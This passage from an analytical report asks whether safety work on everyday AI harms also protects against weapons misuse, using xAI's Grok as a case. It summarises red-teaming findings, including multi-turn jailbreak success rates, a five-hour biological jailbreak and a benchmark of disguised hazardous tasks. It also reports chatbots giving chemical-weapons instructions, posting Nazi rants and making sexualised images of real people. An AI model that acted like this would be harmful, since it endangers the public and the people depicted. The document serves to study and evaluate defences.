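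A category's content can change even when its name stays the same. For the Fable 5 release, Anthropic rewrote its set of violence requests. The old set focused more on rhetoric, such as persuasive justifications for violence, while the new one concentrates on practical help with planning mass attacks. In this report's terms, the category moved from offensive output towards weapons uplift. Anyone comparing violence scores published before and after the change could mistake a difference between the two areas for a change in the model.

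## Whether work on everyday harms protects against catastrophic misuse

A developer with a limited safety budget would like one programme of work to do two jobs. If fixing hate speech and bad advice about self-harm also made a model safer against weapons misuse, the company could deal with the failures its users complain about and get some protection against catastrophe for free. The argument for expecting this has three premises and a conclusion:

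1. Everyday harms and catastrophic misuse both arise because developers cannot make models behave reliably as intended.
2. Fixes for one kind of harm carry over to the other.
3. Everyday failures are frequent and visible, so they teach developers lessons that rare catastrophes cannot.
4. Work on everyday harms therefore also protects against catastrophe.

*AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, a 2023 TIME essay by Brauner and Chan, defends a version of the first premise. Brauner and Chan had helped to organise a public statement about the risk of extinction from AI, which critics said distracted from present-day harms. They replied that the extinction risk and the present-day harms "share a common core". One of their examples is an algorithm that a health system designed to allocate care by need. It used past spending to estimate need, and so discriminated against Black patients, on whom less had been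 spent. Brauner and Chan fear that the same inability to build systems that do what their designers intend would be disastrous in systems more capable than people.

The catastrophe the essay considers is extinction caused by AI that nobody can control, which is very different from a person using an obedient chatbot to make a weapon. The essay also lists competition and limited accountability among the root causes, and acknowledges that work on present harms "sometimes differs" from work on extinction. Its remedies are public oversight of data and computing power, independent audits, human oversight of critical decisions, and more money for safety research. A country could adopt all four even if no technical fix for one harm worked against another, so the essay is better evidence for shared institutions than for shared technical fixes.

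Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that language models produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of what was in their training data, and that many catastrophic risks are larger versions of social harms that researchers already study. They want AI companies to stop keeping separate "ethics" and "safety" teams, and they want people who work on toxicity to follow research into models' internal workings.

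Offensive outputs and weapons misuse have a common source, but a defence against one won't necessarily work as well against the other. Data filtering, for example, removed dangerous knowledge much more effectively than it removed toxicity.

### When a model does what its user asks

Misuse does not fit the first premise well. The health algorithm did something nobody wanted, but a chatbot that helps someone with a nerve agent has done what its user wanted. Making models better at following people's intentions would not prevent this, and could make it worse.

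A defender of the argument can reply that "as intended" refers to the developer's intentions. If a developer wants a model to refuse and the model complies, the developer has a reliability problem, whether the request was for a slur or a weapon. That reply covers jailbreaks of both kinds, but not a case where an attacker uses the model's correct answer to a virology question that the developer's policy allows. In that case the model worked as intended, but the developer lacked information about the user.

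The answer also fails when a developer chooses to allow offensive output. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, posted a series of Nazi rants on X. In The Washington Post's *X ordered its Grok chatbot to ‘tell like it is’* (2025), the law professor Nate Persily asked whether users had prodded Grok en masse into the rants or its instructions had been flawed all along. If users had tricked Grok, xAI had a reliability problem much like a weapons jailbreak, but if Grok was following its instructions, making it follow them more reliably would have produced more rants.

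### Whether the fixes carry over

The evidence on the second premise is mixed. Small open models use a common core of refusal features for many kinds of harm, but the UK AI Security Institute's testers needed about five hours to jailbreak one model for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful requests. Much of that model's robustness seems to have been limited to the kinds of harm its developer had worked on.

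Know-how carries over more easily than finished classifiers do. Anthropic built its weapons classifiers with steps similar to those of OpenAI's 2022 moderation team, but it still had to write new rules and generate new training data. A company that built only a hate speech classifier, however good, would have no classifier for weapons, though it could probably build one faster than a company starting from nothing. This supports a weaker version of the premise, that work on everyday harms makes protection against weapons misuse easier to build.

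Work on everyday harms could also reduce catastrophic risk even if the two kinds of defence had no technical overlap. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, argue that some effects of present AI systems make a catastrophe from another source more likely or weaken people's ability to respond to it. They concentrate on the balance of power between states, companies and citizens, and on the quality of information. For example, widespread AI-written abuse aimed at doctors might make people less willing to follow medical advice during a deliberate outbreak. Reducing the abuse would then help to contain the outbreak, even if the model's safeguards against bioweapons did not change. This is a reason to care about everyday harms, but it is not evidence that the defences share technical roots.

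### What everyday failures can teach

Whether developers learn from failures depends on how many they hear about. A rough formula for the number of reports is

reports = n × p × r

where n is the number of conversations, p is the chance that a conversation goes wrong, and r is the chance that somebody reports it. With a billion conversations, a failure rate of one in a million and one report for every ten failures, a company would receive 100 examples to study. These figures are invented, but large chatbots do operate at that sort of scale.

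For weapons misuse, p is probably much smaller, and r may be close to zero when the failure matters most, because an attacker who gets a working protocol has strong reason to keep quiet, while a user who gets a racist tirade may post a screenshot. If a company hears nothing about weapons misuse, there may have been none, or the people who succeeded may have hidden it.

In its risk management framework of August 2025, xAI (2025) endorsed something like the third premise. The company wrote that it monitors how the public uses Grok on X, and that this helps it find and reduce risks faster, including weapons misuse. Ordinary users have exposed failures to guard against weapons misuse. In February 2025, according to The Daily Dot's *‘Turn it off’*, early users of Grok 3 complained that it readily gave out information on chemical weapons, and one described receiving hundreds of pages of instructions.

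Routine monitoring can also catch requests about weapons. The Next Web reports that hundreds of ChatGPT users began asking about poisons and biological weapons after an upgrade to the model. Experts who examined some of the conversations judged the information dangerously accurate, and OpenAI banned the accounts. Most of these users were presumably not trying hard to avoid detection.

A model's response to a single request is a poor guide to how it will hold up against a determined attacker who keeps trying. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* compares the success rates of single-request and multi-turn attacks on 15 models. With multi-turn attacks, the rate rose from 2.19% to 11.16% for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 2.74% to 24.68% for GPT-5.4. It rose by over 54 percentage points for Gemini 3 Pro and a version of Grok 4.1, but fell for three Amazon models. The two rates differed by more than 15 points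 for eight of the 15 models, so a developer who studied only single requests that had gone wrong would have misjudged most of the models, some badly.

To deal with either everyday harms or catastrophic misuse, a company needs a channel for reports, a team that attacks its own models, and engineers who can quickly retrain and release a classifier. Everyday failures give these people practice. A company that takes months to correct a fault its users complain about every day would probably also be slow to respond to a new universal jailbreak for biology. But this practice helps only if the company wants to fix the failures it finds.

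### The Grok image scandal

xAI looks at first like a natural experiment on whether the two defences can come apart, because it combined weapons filters with a permissive attitude to sexual content. In xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), dated 17 November, the company reported using input filters against requests about bioweapons, chemical weapons, self-harm and child sexual abuse material.

Six weeks later, Grok was producing sexualised pictures of real people. The social network X had added xAI's image-editing tools in December, so anyone with an account could ask Grok to alter a photograph. The Centre for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated that Grok generated 3 million sexualised images in the 11 days from 29 December to 8 January, and that about 23,000 appeared to show children. On 31 December, xAI (2025) published a framework that describes a "basic refusal policy" for serious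 crime and heightened safeguards against weapons of mass destruction.

*Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, reports that xAI originally told several teams to skip sexual material when they reviewed Grok's outputs, so that the chatbot would not learn to make it. By the summer of 2025 it had dropped this rule for at least some teams. Safety staff at X repeatedly warned managers that the tools could produce illegal images of children or celebrities. A post in June about Grok undressing women in photographs drew more than 27 million views.

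So xAI had many visible failures to learn from, but it gave the tool to more people anyway. It had a commercial reason to do so. Daily downloads of the Grok app in the first 19 days of January were 72% higher than in the same period of December. Musk said that he knew of no naked images of minors, that Grok refuses to make anything illegal, and that the company immediately fixes any bug that "adversarial hacking" exposes. But Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, argues that the company removed its guardrails or never built them. The reporting on staff instructions fits Vergnolle's account better, at least for adult sexual content.

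One technical weakness was that X mostly detected child sexual abuse material by comparing pictures with a database of known illegal images, which would not include a picture Grok had just made. An established defence against an everyday harm therefore failed against a new version of the same harm, which is some reason to doubt that such defences will extend to weapons.

Regulators responded quickly, but the problem continued. Britain's online safety regulator, Ofcom (2026), opened an investigation on 12 January and three days later welcomed new restrictions from X. The European Commission opened its own investigation on 26 January, according to The Herald's *Elon Musk’s Grok faces global scrutiny for sexualised AI deepfakes* (2026). Between those dates, Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) rated Grok's overall risk "Unacceptable".

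Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that in June Wired found dozens of non-consensual sexual deepfakes still available on Grok's website. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites a Reuters finding that Grok would still make sexualised images of people even when the user said those people had not consented. By October, Ofcom had only just reached the stage of deciding whether X had broken the law.

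### Two products or two defences?

The scandal over Grok's abusive images is weak evidence that the two defences are separable, because it doesn't show that the same model resisted weapons requests and produced the images. xAI's published safety results mostly concern text, and Grok passes image requests to a separate tool called Grok Imagine.

xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (April 2026) reports that the model complied with almost none of several thousand harmful requests in chat, and with 1% to 2% when users added jailbreaks. xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (July 2026) reports that the newer model complied with no harmful requests involving child safety and refused about 97% to 98% of dangerous requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All of these figures could be accurate while the image tool continued to undress people. They suggest that, at least for text, xAI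 used the same refusal training and similar filters against both kinds of harm.

xAI's permissiveness is also partly a matter of where it draws the line. It trains Grok to refuse requests with a clear intent to break the law "without over-refusing sensitive or controversial queries". It promises not to restrict any legitimate use and never to fall back to another model, as Anthropic does with biology questions. In xAI's *Biosecurity at the frontier* (2026), the company rates the risk from refusing useful biological work as equal to the risk of aiding malicious use. If xAI applied this to each request separately, so that c = L in the threshold formula, it would block only requests that were more likely than not to be harmful. Its weapons filters are presumably stricter than that, but a company that sees the balance this way will tend to tolerate more borderline requests in every area.

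### What outsiders found about Grok and weapons

xAI would show that the defences are separable only if its weapons safeguards were good when its image safeguards were bad. There is little sign of this in January 2026. Siddiqui and colleagues report that xAI's AI safety team, which was responsible for preventing major harms such as cyberweapons, had only two or three people for most of 2025, while rivals had dozens. Staff at X struggled to find out which xAI team to contact with their concerns. *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*, published by The Decoder, cites a former employee who claims that there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company" and that Musk regarded safety measures as censorship.

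xAI had also disclosed little. It launched Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report (Fortune, 2025) and published a model card the following month. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, an essay by an outside critic, faults xAI for claiming to have filters for biological and chemical weapons without explaining what they were or how well they worked, and calls the company's claims dubious.

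On this evidence, xAI in early 2026 is a better example of a company neglecting both kinds of defence than of the two being separable. It also fits the part of Brauner and Chan's argument about competition and weak accountability. A company that is competing for users and has almost no safety staff will probably do badly on both kinds of harm, even if the two have nothing in common inside the model.

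In July, xAI reported that Grok 4.5 complied with only 0.73% of harmful requests under attack, but FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* shows that an attacker could jailbreak it very cheaply. By the autumn, the next version, Grok 4.6, had done better in a different test. The benchmark in LatchBio's *Analyzing Grok 4.6 Safeguards* mixes routine biology tasks with 46 hazardous ones that look like ordinary research, for instance because somebody has mislabelled a file containing a virus. Grok 4.6 refused 59.2% of the hazardous tasks and completed 64.8% of the routine ones. No other model LatchBio tested exceeded 50% on both.

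LatchBio combines the two rates with a harmonic mean:

score = 2 × R × C / (R + C)

Here R is the share of hazardous tasks refused and C is the share of routine tasks completed. A model that refused everything would have R = 1 and C = 0, so it would score 0. Grok 4.6 scores 2 × 0.592 × 0.648 / 1.24, or about 0.62.

Nearly all the refusals came from the model's own reasoning about the task, not from filters. Versions of Grok 4.6 that LatchBio had tested earlier did significantly worse, which suggests that xAI improved the biology refusals quite quickly. About a month later, Grok was still making sexualised images of people who had not agreed to them. This contrast is much better evidence than the January scandal was that one company can improve one defence and leave the other weak. But it compares a text model with an image tool, and a model that fails to refuse about four in ten disguised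 hazards is hardly secure.

The scandal may even have improved xAI's defences against weapons misuse. Siddiqui and colleagues report that xAI afterwards tried to recruit more people for its AI safety team, which also deals with cyberweapons. At least one of the new posts was for detecting abuse, spam and threats to children. No published evidence connects the new staff to Grok 4.6's results in biology, but public anger about an everyday harm could plausibly strengthen a company's defences against a catastrophic one by leading it to expand its safety team.

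### Whether weapons safeguards help with everyday harms

Weapons safeguards seem to do little directly against everyday harms. Fable 5 handled conversations about self-harm about as well with its weapons classifiers as without them. Strict weapons safeguards could still help indirectly, because a company that has built account monitoring and hired a good red team can also use both against harassment.

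Weapons work may also draw attention away from everyday harms. Outside testers given an early version of Grok 4.20 covered a variety of subjects "with a focus on catastrophic risk", even though xAI published the results only three months after the image scandal. According to the Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test*, the US government's agreements with AI companies on pre-release testing cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. An executive order of June 2026 adds classified tests of cyber capabilities. Neither the agreements nor the order covers hate speech, self-harm or sexual abuse material.

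It is harder to show that this attention reduces work on everyday harms. X's three annual risk reports under European law never assessed Grok, as Vergnolle points out, and one of them classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Weapons work can't have displaced much other work at a company whose team for major harms had two or three members. The company could have hired more people for both areas.

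*Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price, 2023) gives a reason to favour work on catastrophic misuse where budgets really are fixed. The worse a possible disaster, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously. Price is writing about extinction from AI, but the principle applies equally to a biological attack. Price also thinks that limited time and money call for addressing short-term and long-term risks together, since too much specialisation is inefficient.

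The principle helps a developer decide which risks deserve attention, but the developer also needs to know how much additional spending on each would achieve. Suppose spending $1 million on weapons safeguards reduces the chance of an attack that would kill a million people by 1 in 100,000. That saves ten lives on average. If the same money would prevent 15 deaths by improving conversations about suicide, it is better spent on the everyday work, even though the attack would be far worse than any single suicide. Harding and Kirk-Giannini similarly think that work on catastrophic harms should get priority when it reduces harm more, but not automatically, and they suspect it often won't reduce harm more.

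Nobody can measure the 1 in 100,000 figure for weapons safeguards. Price recalls that NASA's managers aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure on the Space Shuttle, while its engineers estimated the risk at about 1 in 100 launches. If the safeguards figure were wrong by the same factor of 1,000 in either direction, the $1 million might save 10,000 lives on average, or almost none.
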